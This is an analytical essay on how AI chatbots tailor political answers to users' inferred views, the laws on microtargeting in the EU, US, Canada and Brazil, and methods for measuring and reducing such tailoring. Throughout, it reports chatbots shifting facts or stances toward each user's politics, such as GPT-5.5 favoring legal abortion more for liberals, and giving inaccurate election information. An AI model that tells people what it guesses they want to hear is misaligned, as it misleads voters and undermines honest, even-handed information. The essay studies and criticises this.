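The 2026 audit grew out of an earlier MIT study that collected 16 million AI responses about the 2024 election. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* explains that the researchers added phrases such as "I am a Republican" or "I am a woman" to otherwise identical questions. Kulp (2025) reports in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* that they found the models "sensitive to steering". The 2026 audit had no firm results by September. The team told Hsu, in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, that it was too early for definitive conclusions about bias or accuracy and that it was still working out how to analyze the data rigorously.

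Journalists and campaign groups mostly tested whether the answers were correct. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides in which chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48 percent. Those errors are a more obvious problem than a tenth of a point of slant, but the review doesn't show whether Democrats and Republicans got different guides.

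One accuracy test did find a difference between groups of users. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, put 2,400 election questions to six models. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that 29 percent of answers to ordinary questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Greenwood's *Voters Are Asking AI About Elections. The Results Are Mixed* (2026) reports that 55 percent of answers in Spanish were inaccurate or incomplete. Leading questions made little difference. Only about 1 percent of English answers supported the assumption in a leading question, such as that noncitizens were voting in Ohio without getting caught.

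The choice of chatbot can matter far more than its memory of the user. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) summarizes a TechCrunch story about a test by Convovo, a research and design studio led by a Cornell professor. Convovo asked two models through their APIs to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races, without hedging. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent. Neither model adapted much to each district's partisan lean. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

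OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The Princeton results partly support this, because ChatGPT almost never named a candidate in participants' own accounts. Forcing a chatbot to choose a candidate can still reveal a lean that users don't normally see, but it can't show how much of that lean remains when the chatbot describes both candidates.

Users of different chatbots may also get their information from the same website. Duncan and Schaul (2026), in *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine*, report that in tests by The Washington Post, ChatGPT cited a small website called the Ballot Brief in 22 percent of its answers about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75 percent. The site's founder used AI agents to compile its candidate profiles. A mistake in a profile could reach supporters of both parties,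 whatever their chatbots had stored about them.

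## How laws and platforms responded to microtargeting, and what reaches chatbots

Most platform rules and laws against microtargeting regulate either advertisements or personal data. In the EU, several probably cover a political party's own chatbot. The rules hardly affect a general assistant that leans toward its user's views without anyone paying for it, and none requires an assistant to give two users the same answer.

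### What platforms tried on their own

Facebook opened its ad archive in the United States in 2018, a step toward Titova's remedy of publishing every message. In 2021 the German archive still didn't show how advertisers had chosen their audiences. Meta later added some of this information, and reporters used it for Axios' *Targeting two Americas* (2022), which analyzed more than 93,000 targeting choices on Facebook and Instagram by 25 US campaigns, party committees and independent political groups.

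The year before, Meta had banned advertisers from targeting people by "sensitive" criteria such as race, sexual orientation, and political or religious views. Campaigns turned to consumer tastes instead. More than 900 Democratic ads excluded fans of the podcaster Joe Rogan, the most common criterion in the data, and hundreds excluded fans of Bass Pro Shops, which sells hunting and fishing gear. Republicans targeted people who ate at Chick-fil-A, and dozens of their ads excluded people interested in Trader Joe's and Whole Foods Market.

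Axios didn't measure how well these tastes predicted anyone's politics, and the Rogan filter must have removed some likely Democrats. But a rough proxy can be enough, since a targeted appeal can help a campaign even if many of the people who see it are outside the intended group. Campaigns' frequent use of exclusions also suggests that they worry about reaching the wrong people. Laura Edelson, a researcher at New York University, told Axios that politicians want to keep an ad away from people it would put off.

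A chatbot developer that deleted every stored remark about politics would have the same problem as Meta. GPT-4o could tell Republicans from Democrats fairly well by combining their comments from nonpolitical Reddit forums, so a long record of a user's podcasts and shopping trips might reveal much of what the developer had deleted.

Meta's archive also gives targeting data only for the last 7, 30 or 90 days, according to Votta, a University of Amsterdam researcher who monitored 11,127 political advertisers with Who Targets Me. Anyone who wants to know a year later how a campaign chose its audiences must rely on someone having saved the data.

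Such an archive would be hard to build for chatbots. A sponsor wants many people to see an ad, so publishing it harms nobody's privacy. A chatbot conversation contains the user's own words, and the answer may make little sense without them. Publishing every answer would expose the people the archive was supposed to protect.

From January 2020, Google let advertisers target election ads in the United States only by age, gender and location down to the postal code, or by the subject of the page where the ad appeared. But Bressanelli and Bernardi (2026), in *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising*, a briefing for the European Parliament, explain that Google defined election ads narrowly in the EU and didn't apply the same restrictions to other political ads or ads about issues.

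A developer could copy this approach by withholding stored memories whenever a user asks about an election. It would then have to decide which questions count, since one about hospital waiting times may or may not be political. The rule also wouldn't cover what the user had said in the same conversation.

Twitter went further and stopped accepting political ads in November 2019. After Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, it relaxed its rules on issue ads in January 2023 and allowed ads by US candidates and parties again that August. The ban applied only to paid ads, so it was no model for regulating chatbot answers, which nobody pays to place. The reversal is more relevant because AI companies' political rules are also voluntary, and a new owner or a change of strategy can end them.

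### What privacy law achieved

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data that reveal political opinions, which organizations may use only under narrow conditions, such as with the person's explicit consent. noyb objected that Facebook had evaluated users' political views in the background and that the German parties had used the results to choose their audiences. It accepts that showing political ads to Facebook users is not unlawful in itself.

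In March 2023 noyb filed complaints against six parties, including the Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats, the Greens and the AfD. It did not file one against the FDP, which had placed the two climate ads, but the Berlin data protection authority soon opened its own investigation into that party. In February 2025, just before the next federal election, noyb reported that the authorities hadn't decided any of the complaints.

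noyb's *C061-06 Partei DIE LINKE*, a log of the case against the Left party, shows how little happened. The authority acknowledged the complaint in April 2023. Every later entry is a request or reminder from noyb, the last of them in March 2026, and the case was still pending that spring. By then Germans had voted in another federal election, so a ruling could no longer affect either of the campaigns.

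A complaint that noyb filed against the European Commission in 2023 got further. The Commission had used X, formerly Twitter, to seek support in the Netherlands for a proposed law against child sexual abuse material. Critics call the proposal "chat control" because it would let authorities scan private messages. The campaign excluded users associated with keywords such as "brexit", "Marine Le Pen", "Giorgia Meloni" and "Christian". According to noyb, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, found that the Commission had illegally used sensitive data on people's political views.

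The case matters for proxies for political views, because some of these keywords don't name one. noyb argued that the only reason to exclude "brexit" was to avoid people who sympathized with it. On that reasoning, an advertiser who targets fans of certain podcasts or bands instead of a political category is still using political data. The ruling applied a law that covers only EU institutions, but that law is very similar to the GDPR.

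The EDPS only reprimanded the Commission, and thought a fine unnecessary because the Commission had stopped the practice. According to a comment in Brussels Signal's *EC illegally targeted adverts at citizens using sensitive personal data, watchdog finds* (2024), the EDPS could have imposed a ban, but the legal framework for EU institutions made a fine unlikely. The Commission had proposed new limits on political targeting in 2021, so it almost certainly knew about the concern.

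Britain's inquiry into Cambridge Analytica brought quicker but small penalties. In 2018 the Information Commissioner fined Facebook £500,000, the maximum the law then allowed. A court later fined Cambridge Analytica's parent firm, SCL Elections, £15,000 for failing to obey an order to give an American academic the data it held on him. Both penalties concerned how the companies handled data, not what Cambridge Analytica's ads had told voters.

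Privacy law has the same limit with chatbots. It could apply to a memory feature, since CJR reported that many ChatGPT memories contain sensitive information. If the EDPS's reasoning carries over, even a stored remark about Brexit could count as political data, and the developer would then need explicit consent or another legal basis. But consent only permits the use of the data, and the GDPR doesn't require a chatbot's answers to one user to be consistent with its answers to others. The GDPR also gives users a right to see what a company has stored about them. A truck driver could use that right to find out what a chatbot remembers about them, but not what it told the climate volunteer.

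### The EU's law on political advertising

The European Union's next attempt was *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024), which has applied in full since October 10, 2025. According to *Political Advertising After the TTPA* (Sifaoui, 2025), it followed "a long series of failures in voluntary platform governance".

A message counts as political advertising if it meets two conditions. First, it must be something that people normally pay for, be produced in-house, or be part of a political advertising campaign. Second, it must either come from a political actor, such as a party, a candidate or a minister, or be "liable and designed" to influence an election, voting behavior or a lawmaking process. Opinions expressed in a personal capacity don't count. Neither does content under a publisher's editorial responsibility, unless a third party pays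 for it.

The second condition covers many issue ads. ExxonMobil's appeal to conservatives to help stop "unnecessary regulations" would probably meet it if the ad ran in Europe, although Facebook didn't recognize most of Exxon's ads as political.

A company that publishes political ads as a service has to label each one, name its sponsor and say whether the ad was targeted. A notice with the ad gives the amount paid, the source of the money and, where feasible, the number of views. Online ads must also go into a public European repository, which keeps them for seven years.

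The strictest rules concern online targeting that uses personal data. Whoever controls the data must have collected it from the person concerned, and that person must have consented explicitly and separately to its use for political advertising. Profiling people using sensitive data, such as political opinions, is illegal even with consent. If a European campaign used the Obama campaign's Facebook tool for ads, it would break the first rule, because the tool got data about people from their friends. The Obama campaign's estimates of which issues would persuade each voter would probably break the ban on profiling, since they drew on voters' ratings of the president.

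Newsletters to members and subscribers are exempt, but only if the sender doesn't use personal data to choose who gets which message. Anyone else who targets voters must explain which groups an ad was aimed at, what kinds of data were used and whether AI was used to target or deliver it.

The regulation doesn't govern what an ad may claim, so a party could follow all these rules and still make contradictory promises. The FDP could still run its two climate ads, but its rivals could find both in the repository and ask which one the party meant.

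Fines for breaking the rules can reach 6 percent of a sponsor's annual budget or a company's worldwide turnover. Bressanelli and Bernardi point out that there is no minimum fine and each country sets its own penalties, so companies may choose to base themselves where the penalties are mildest.

### What followed

Google and Meta stopped accepting political ads in the EU before the regulation took full effect. Google said the regulation's definition of political advertising covered so many issues that the company couldn't reliably identify such ads at scale. Meta, in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), cited "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty. Bressanelli and Bernardi note some doubt that a company like Google lacked the resources, and think the platforms chose to avoid the risk rather than judge ads case by case.

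The withdrawal presumably ended most paid microtargeting on the two companies' services, which the GDPR had not done in seven years. Candidates can still post on Facebook and Instagram for free, and Meta's algorithm still determines who sees the posts. The rules on labels and notices don't apply to posts that nobody has paid to create or promote.

The public record of political ads also shrank, although the law was meant to expand it. Google removed seven years of EU political ads from its archive. The European repository that should have filled the gap still did not exist in May 2026. According to a draft of the European Commission's *Guidance to support the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2025), publishers don't have to submit ads to the repository until it opens.

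Bressanelli and Bernardi report that some political ads also evaded the ban during Hungary's 2026 parliamentary campaign, running on platforms before anyone identified them as political. They give no count, so the number may have been small. But an ad that evades a ban is unlikely to carry a label, so its viewers may know less about who paid for it than they would have known before the law. They argue that the Commission should make platforms put such ads in the repository anyway.

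Judging by the field experiments, the loss of these ads probably changed few votes. It may matter more to small parties and groups that relied on cheap online ads.

American law requires much less, with no federal equivalent of the GDPR or of Regulation 2024/900. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that more than 30 states have laws on AI-generated media that apply to political advertising, but that no federal law covers such ads. The state laws mostly require disclaimers on deepfakes, which are realistic AI imitations of real people. Those requirements would not cover a chatbot that gave a liberal and a conservative opposite judgments on a tax in plain text, because it would not be imitating anyone.

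### A party's own chatbot

A party that builds a chatbot to win votes seems to fall under EU Regulation 2024/900, because the party is a political actor and the law covers messages it publishes "by any means". But the requirements for labels, notices and the repository apply only when somebody provides an advertising service. Only the targeting rules apply to in-house work, and the Commission's draft guidance confirms that they bind parties that do their own targeting.

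Whether tailoring an answer counts as targeting is less certain. The regulation defines targeting as using personal data to address a political ad only to a specific person or group. A party could argue that it hasn't selected anyone, because the user opened the chatbot and asked a question. But if the chatbot writes an answer for one voter based on what she has said about her union, it arguably addresses that message to her alone. The regulation's preamble supports this second reading, since it describes targeted ads as usually having "tailored content".

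If the second reading is right, the chatbot would need the voter's explicit consent before using what she told it. Even with her consent, it couldn't profile her by her political opinions, so it couldn't legally infer that she leans left and then choose arguments to match. Taken literally, this reading might even require consent before the chatbot could answer a nurse's question with an example about nurses, which would make the chatbot much less useful. The European Data Protection Board, which is to write guidelines on the targeting rules, was still consulting interested groups in March 2026.

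The labeling rules might apply again if a party hires an AI company. The regulation exempts suppliers of "ancillary" services such as printing and computing, as long as they have no direct influence on an ad's content. This exemption fits a company that rents out servers much better than one whose model writes every sentence, although the AI company could argue that the party's instructions determine what the model writes.

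In Canada, a chatbot on a political party's own website can fall outside the advertising rules. *Governing AI Persuasion*, Lin's policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, explains that the country's election agency treats an online message as advertising only if placing it costs money, or normally would. Putting a chatbot on the party's own site has no placement cost, so the chatbot doesn't have to name its sponsor or appear in a platform's ad registry. The party must still count the cost of developing and running the chatbot toward its spending limit.

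Visitors to a party's website can usually guess whose chatbot they are using. The gap is more serious when a less familiar group sends out a chatbot by email or text message, because the Vienna experiment suggests that voters benefit from knowing whose side a speaker is on.

Lin recommends treating paid distribution of a chatbot as advertising, for example when a party pays another website to host it. Lin also compares the computing cost of each conversation to the price of placing an ad. The comparison is weak, because a party also pays to run its website, and that expense doesn't make the website an ad under Canadian law.

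Lin also proposes replacing the public archive with private records. A chatbot's answers vary too much from user to user for an ad registry, so sponsors would keep written instructions on what the chatbot may promote and which claims it must not make, and give them to the authorities on request. These records would expose a party that told its chatbot to promise different things to drivers and climate volunteers, but not a chatbot that made such promises because of how its developer trained the underlying model.

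Ordinary liability law is unlikely to fill the gap. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot. The tribunal could calculate the customer's financial loss, but Lin points out that nobody can put a figure on the harm political misinformation does to an election.

The EU's AI Act would impose further duties on a party's persuasive chatbot. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence an election or how people vote, which describes such a chatbot well. The category excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics. High-risk systems must meet requirements such as risk management, documentation and automatic record-keeping, and the records could let an authority compare what the chatbot told different people.

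These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, Bressanelli and Bernardi reported that both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, favored postponing them until December 2, 2027. That delay would let parties use chatbots in any campaign before then without meeting the requirements.

### An assistant with no sponsor

Suppose a general assistant gives the truck driver and the climate volunteer opposite judgments of the carbon tax, though no party has asked it to and the developer hasn't tried to influence the vote. This is almost certainly not political advertising under Regulation 2024/900. According to Bressanelli and Bernardi, the Commission's final guidelines require a message to be both likely to influence an election and designed to do so. The regulation's preamble adds that this design can't be inferred from the effect alone.

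A different motive would change the result. If a party paid to have its policy mentioned in the answer, the message would be an ordinary political ad and would need a label. If a company secretly trained its assistant to favor a candidate, that could count as in-house political advertising, and the targeting rules would then apply. A company that notices the drift and keeps it because users like it is harder to classify. It chose to keep the drift, but it did so to please customers, which is probably not what the law means by "design."

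Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, reports that OpenAI is already testing ads in ChatGPT, and worries that campaigns could use chatbots to tailor their message to each small group. The *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from August, would require AI tools to disclose sponsored content, but it would not address slant that nobody had paid for.

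The AI Act's election category also depends on a system's intended purpose. A general assistant can influence votes, but its developer doesn't offer it for that, so the category probably doesn't apply. The act separately bans systems that sort people by political orientation using biometric data, such as images of their faces. That ban doesn't cover guessing someone's politics from typed remarks about church and hunting.

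Brazil has regulated chatbots directly. In March 2026 its electoral court banned them from giving voting advice, paid or unpaid. Telecom Live's *Chatbots at the ballot box* (2026) reports that six months before October's presidential election, chatbots were still answering questions about who the best candidate was. In July the court issued *Portaria nº 463, de 27 de julho de 2026*, an order setting the terms and deadlines for internet companies' plans to comply with its election rules. The order covers generative AI services.

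Even if every company obeyed a ban, it would miss most of the tailoring that researchers have measured. In the Princeton audit, ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate outright, and the slant seemed to come from what it emphasized. Erikson argues that a ban also deprives people of a source that can adapt to their level of interest and knowledge, whereas conventional voting guides tend to attract educated people who already follow politics.

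Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority tested popular chatbots, found that they recommended two of the 15 parties far too often, and warned voters. One in ten Dutch citizens planned to ask a chatbot for voting advice in that election. The finding concerned accuracy rather than tailoring, since a chatbot could favor the same two parties with every user. Still, the test shows that a regulator can investigate chatbots' political answers without waiting for a law on chatbots.

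The EU rules most likely to apply to slant that no one paid for are in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms and search engines. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a status for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU; ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million. OpenAI now has to assess and reduce risks, undergo independent audits, give access to data and publish transparency reports (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). The company had until the end of November to comply (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*), so the effects are not yet known.

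The DSA requires a company to assess risks of negative effects on elections, whether or not anyone sponsored or intended them. If OpenAI found that memory made ChatGPT's answers more partisan, it would have to consider whether the risk was serious enough to need correcting. The act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, but it doesn't require identical answers for every user. OpenAI could argue that the average shift in the Princeton audit was too small to matter, and a regulator might reply that the average could hide a few large shifts.

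The designation also leaves gaps. Vermeulen and Lemoine tie the new duties to ChatGPT's search function, which only some of its users use. The duties may still cover many of the answers that matter most, because memory had its largest effect on questions about news, which a chatbot often has to look up. But they might not cover an opinion on abortion that the model writes without searching. Other assistants don't automatically get the same status. In July the Civil Liberties Union for Europe called for general-purpose AI systems to be regulated as very large search engines, according to MLex (2026). The group had tested ChatGPT and Gemini during the Hungarian election and found their guidance often "unreliable" and "inconsistent".

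Access to data may prove the most useful of the DSA's requirements. The Princeton researchers had to recruit volunteers to study the effects of memory. OpenAI could run the same comparison on a much larger scale, and European researchers may now be able to request data that would help them check the results. They would still need to protect users' privacy, because the conversations that best show how an assistant adapts to people also reveal the most about them.

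## Ways to detect and reduce claims that depend on the user

A chatbot often has good reasons to give two people different answers. It should answer a Spanish question in Spanish, explain inflation to a 12-year-old in simpler words, and perhaps use freight rates as an example for the truck driver. Some facts also depend on where the user lives. A voter in Ohio needs different registration rules, deadlines and voting locations from a voter in Maine. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT gave American users this information, which the organization Democracy Works had compiled with state and local officials.

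A model's answer to a factual question shouldn't change with the user or the language. *Who's Asking?* (2025), which tested models on factual questions from various invented users, points out that the accurate answer to a simple factual question generally doesn't depend on who asks it. In tests before the midterms, chatbots made mistakes far more often in Spanish than in English.

### Hard cases

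To decide whether a personal detail should change an answer, it often helps to write the detail into the question and imagine somebody else asking it. Suppose a 70-year-old woman asks what to do about feeling dizzy when she stands up. Her grandson should get the same advice if he asks what a 70-year-old woman should do about it. Her age can change the advice because it is part of the medical problem, but her political party should not. OpenAI (2025) makes a similar distinction in its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. Under these rules, the assistant should consider relevant context and ignore irrelevant details, so it must give identical proofs by "Maria" and "Mike" the same score.

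Even a relevant detail about the user can change a model's advice in the wrong direction. Kearney and colleagues found that, given the same symptoms, two models were less likely to advise older users to see a doctor, although age is usually a reason for more caution. A tester who accepted every age-related difference as justified would miss this.

Voting advice should depend on what the voter wants, so people with different priorities can get different recommendations, as they would from a voting guide. But if a Democrat and a Republican both say only that the cost of living matters most to them, they should get the same recommendation and the same account of each candidate's record.

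Memory can still help the chatbot work out what the user is asking. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the Giants' roster, and the assistant remembers that this user follows the San Francisco baseball team, not the New York football team. The assistant uses the memory to choose the right roster without changing who is on it. Similarly, when someone asks how to vote, a chatbot could draw on its memory that they were concerned about hospitals. It should mention that it is doing so, because the user may care more about something else by now.

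The hardest case is a user who wants agreement on a question of values, such as whether abortion is wrong. No fact settles the answer, so accuracy can't be the standard. OpenAI lets the assistant empathize with the user's view but not change its stance solely to agree, and lists "I like whichever president you like!" as a violation. Reassurance is sometimes fine, and OpenAI approves of answering "Absolutely!" when someone asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. The chatbot could give the same reply to someone who asks whether it is OK to stay home, because the two answers don't conflict. But if it told one user that abortion should be legal and another that it should be banned, it would have to withdraw at least one of those claims.

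Users can also ask for a one-sided answer. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes the aim as objectivity by default, "with the user in control". A climate volunteer who asks for the best case for a carbon tax knows that she is getting one side. She wouldn't know this if the chatbot gave her that side because it guessed she would like it.

### Measuring how much answers depend on the user

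To separate the effect of the user from the random variation in a chatbot's answers, testers can ask one question several times as each of several users, score the answers and calculate:

audience dependence = average difference between answers to different users − average difference between repeated answers to the same user

The Princeton audit used a version of this formula to compare answers with and without memory. The table applies it, using invented numbers, to four imaginary chatbots that the truck driver and the climate volunteer ask about the carbon tax. A score of 0 means the tax does only harm, 10 means it does only good, and refusals count as 5, as in many tests of political bias.

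| Chatbot | Answers to the driver | Answers to the volunteer | Difference between users | Difference for the same user | Audience dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 and 4 | 7 and 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 3 or 8 at random | 3 or 8 at random | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| C | 0 in 10% of conversations, otherwise refuses | 10 in 10% of conversations, otherwise refuses | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| D | 5 in 10% of conversations, otherwise refuses | 5 in 90% of conversations, otherwise refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |

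Chatbot A clearly adapts its position. Each answer it gives the driver differs from each answer it gives the volunteer by 3 to 5 points, while repeated answers to the same user differ by only 1 point. Chatbot B is erratic, but it treats both users alike. A tester who asked it once as each user would get two different answers half the time and might mistake the difference for tailoring.

Chatbot C gives the driver and the volunteer opposite answers whenever it answers at all, but it refuses so often that its audience dependence is only 0.1. If testers leave out the refusals, the score rises to 10, the highest possible value. Chatbot D always takes the same position but takes it nine times as often with the volunteer, and leaving out refusals doesn't reveal that difference. Testers therefore need to report how often each user gets a position as well as how much those positions differ. Timoneda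 adds that a chatbot can convey a view without taking a position, for example by the way it phrases a refusal.

The formula measures the size of a difference but not its direction, so testers also have to check whether the answers move toward each user's views or away from them. They also have to choose carefully what to score, because tailoring may change only the emphasis, as in the senators' letters on immigration. Testers can catch this by listing the relevant facts in advance and comparing how often each user hears them. For example, the driver might hear about fuel prices in nine answers out of ten, and the volunteer in two out of ten.

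Testers need many answers to detect a small effect. By a rough calculation, they need about 1,600 independent answers from each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, which is about what the Princeton team found. Comparing answers within the same account, as that team did, can reduce the number.

### What the developers' rules cover

Timoneda's observation that developers' published rules don't address inferred politics rests on OpenAI's Model Spec of December 18, 2025, and Anthropic's November 2025 post on political even-handedness. OpenAI has since revised the Spec. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the update of August 18, 2026, covers relationships with teenagers, false or unsupported premises, and the assistant's capabilities and limits, along with some small changes. None of the changes described there concerns users whose politics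 the model has inferred.

The Spec covers part of the problem indirectly. Its rule against sycophancy deals with how users phrase a question and what opinions they state. But OpenAI also ranks its rules by authority, and personalization may not override any rule above the lowest rank, called a guideline. The rules on sycophancy and objectivity rank higher, so if the chatbot remembers a user's hunting trip, that shouldn't change the facts it gives or its stance when the user later asks about gun laws. The rule against avoiding controversial topics is only a guideline, so OpenAI leaves more room for a user's history to affect whether the assistant engages with a question.

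Companies that build on OpenAI's models have more freedom. OpenAI gives the example of a developer who instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and acknowledges that users may not know about the instruction. OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of intentional deception, but a campaign could give its chatbot a fixed political position without breaking the Spec.

Timoneda checked a post that is separate from Anthropic's main rulebook, *Claude's Constitution*. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out in the rulebook the values and behavior that Anthropic wants from Claude, and explain that the text plays a crucial role in training. Timoneda's finding about the post therefore doesn't rule out that Anthropic addresses the issue elsewhere in its rules. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) promises users comprehensive, accurate and balanced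 answers about politics. That promise doesn't settle how similar the answers should be, since two answers can each seem balanced while stressing different facts.

Better wording would help only if the models followed it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target rather than an account of how the models already behave. On moral questions such as euthanasia, OpenAI generally wants the assistant to give context without taking a stance, but GPT-5.5 took a position in most of its answers on abortion when Timoneda's users pressed it. OpenAI does let the assistant pick a side under pressure, and in its example the assistant pretends to flip a coin. But GPT-5.5 favored legal abortion more often for liberals than for conservatives, which a fair coin wouldn't do.

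### What the developers' tests measure

OpenAI's test of political bias comes close to measuring audience dependence, but varies the question instead of the person. It uses about 500 prompts written with different political slants. The Decoder lists the five faults that an AI grader looks for:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- reinforcing the user's stance, which OpenAI calls "user escalation"
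- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing political questions without justification

The grader scores each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (strongly biased). Strongly liberal prompts tended to produce more bias than strongly conservative ones, although the gap seemed smaller in GPT-5 than in earlier models.

User escalation is the item most relevant to tailoring, but a grader who reads one answer at a time can't compare it with the answers other users got. If ChatGPT slanted its account of a rally slightly to the right for Republicans and slightly to the left for Democrats, both versions could pass.

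According to MediaPost, OpenAI found about 30 percent less bias in its GPT-5 models and signs of bias in fewer than 0.01 percent of real answers. The second figure depends heavily on which answers OpenAI counted. If it counted answers on all topics, and one in 50 was political (an invented number), then up to 0.5 percent of political answers showed signs of bias. Neither figure shows whether the biased answers matched the users' politics.

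Anthropic asks Claude to argue for opposing positions and checks whether it does so equally well. TokenFeed's *Claude will help you vote impartially it promises* reports scores of 95 and 96 percent for the latest models in April 2026. This test would catch a model that wrote a good essay for tax cuts and a poor one against them, but it would miss a model that wrote two good essays for anonymous users and favored one side when it had information about who was asking.

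Refusals can also mislead graders. *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes how Anthropic checked its graders by having GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 sometimes rated two answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Such a grader could give a chatbot a top score for even-handedness when it helps one side and politely avoids helping the other.

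OpenAI also tests compliance with the whole Model Spec. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe 596 short conversations that test 225 parts of the Spec. GPT-5 Thinking grades every answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the answer passes if its median grade is at least 6. GPT-4o passed 72 percent of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 percent. Guo and Wolfe warn against reading too much into the absolute scores, which don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it matters in real use.

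The grader scores each answer separately, using a scoring guide specific to that test conversation. To test whether answers depend on the user, OpenAI could run the same political questions with different user histories and compare the answers. It already has the questions and an automated grader, so it would mainly need more computing time.

Outsiders can also check developers against their own rules. *SpecEval* (2025) describes a method in which one AI model writes test prompts for each statement in a developer's published specification. The researchers then give the prompts to the model under test and measure how well it complies. Such an audit can miss issues the specification doesn't cover, because the test prompts are based on its statements. If OpenAI added a rule against changing facts or positions based on a user's inferred politics, outside auditors could test compliance without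 the company's help.

### Changing how the model answers

Developers could train a model to give every user the same facts and position. They would ask it a question without any information about the user, then repeat the question after different introductions, such as the driver's and the volunteer's. They would reward the model when its facts and position matched those in the first answer, but let it change its wording and examples. This training would counteract the reward for agreement that human ratings tend to create.

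The developers' published scores don't isolate the effect of such training. The best evidence that it could work is indirect. In Timoneda's tests, most systems adapted to users' taste in pizza but gave everyone nearly the same answers about climate change. The comparison doesn't show which part of the systems' training caused the difference, or whether such training would work as well on abortion, where the developers have no scientific consensus to train toward.

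The method also has predictable side effects. A model trained to repeat its default answer would spread any slant in that answer to everyone. The models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested leaned toward Democrats' answers by default, so consistency would have meant giving conservatives those answers as well. A model could also be consistent by refusing everybody, so developers would have to penalize unnecessary refusals. They would also have to leave out cases in which the answer should depend on the user's details, or the 70-year-old would get the same medical advice as her grandson.

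Giving the model a political identity doesn't seem to reduce tailoring. Fu and colleagues told five models to answer as a left-wing, centrist or right-wing voter, partly to see whether this would make them resist the user's influence. It changed the models' starting positions but had little effect on how far they moved in response to the user. Telling a chatbot to be a centrist would therefore probably leave most of the tailoring in place.

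A more promising idea is to have the model answer as if it didn't know the user. Christian and Mazor (2026) called this "self-blinding" and proposed it along with "counterfactual self-simulation", in which a model works out what it would have answered without certain information. Fu and colleagues mentioned the proposal as a possible remedy for sycophancy but didn't test it.

A developer could try to keep a model's claims from depending on the user's politics in two ways. The first, which takes less computation, is to instruct the model to ignore what it knows about the user's politics. But the information stays in the text the model processes, and the model may not be able to detect how much it affects the answer. The second is to send the question to another copy of the model that never receives the information. The first copy could then reword that answer to suit the user. This requires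 at least one extra answer per question, though a developer could limit it to political topics.

The system must remove the right details from the question it gives the second copy, which is difficult when the wording itself hints at the user's politics, as "death taxes" does. It must also keep details that matter, such as the user's state in a question about registration deadlines. The first copy could bring the slant back while rewriting the answer. Comparing the two versions would catch some of this and give the developer a running estimate of audience dependence without any test users.

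### Limiting memory and showing users their profile

Turning off memory is simpler, but judging by the Princeton audit, it would remove only a small average shift toward the user's party. ChatGPT would still have access to what users reveal in the current conversation, which produced much larger shifts in Timoneda's tests, and often to their name and location.

Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy cites research by Chang and Chen, who found that personalization can affect an answer that doesn't mention it, so users can't tell from the text whether the chatbot has used information about them. But if the chatbot has no memory, they have to explain their circumstances every time, which would annoy someone who wants help with a long illness or a business.

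Another remedy is to let users see and edit what the chatbot has inferred about them. This could matter because in one study ChatGPT created nearly all its memories without an explicit request from the user. Editing can also change the answers. When Karadal and Keküllüoğlu added political opinions to ChatGPT's memory, its suggestions for improving America changed to match.

But the chatbot may have no stored profile of the user's politics to display. A developer could ask the model for its current guess and show that to the user, as Timoneda did at the end of his conversations. The guess might differ from whatever influenced the answer. Storing it would also create a record of the user's political opinions, which EU law treats as sensitive data.

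Users who see an accurate profile may be happy with it, and warnings on targeted ads removed little of the ads' advantage. Users would learn more from a button that showed how the chatbot would answer the same question without their profile. The driver could then see that the chatbot had left out the household rebate and ask why.

### A counterpart to the ad archive

Auditors could publish chatbot conversations with invented users, because publishing real conversations, as an ad archive publishes ads, would expose the users. They could maintain a standard set of invented users, including a truck driver and a climate volunteer, and have each one put the same political questions to every major chatbot after each update. Anyone could then compare the answers.

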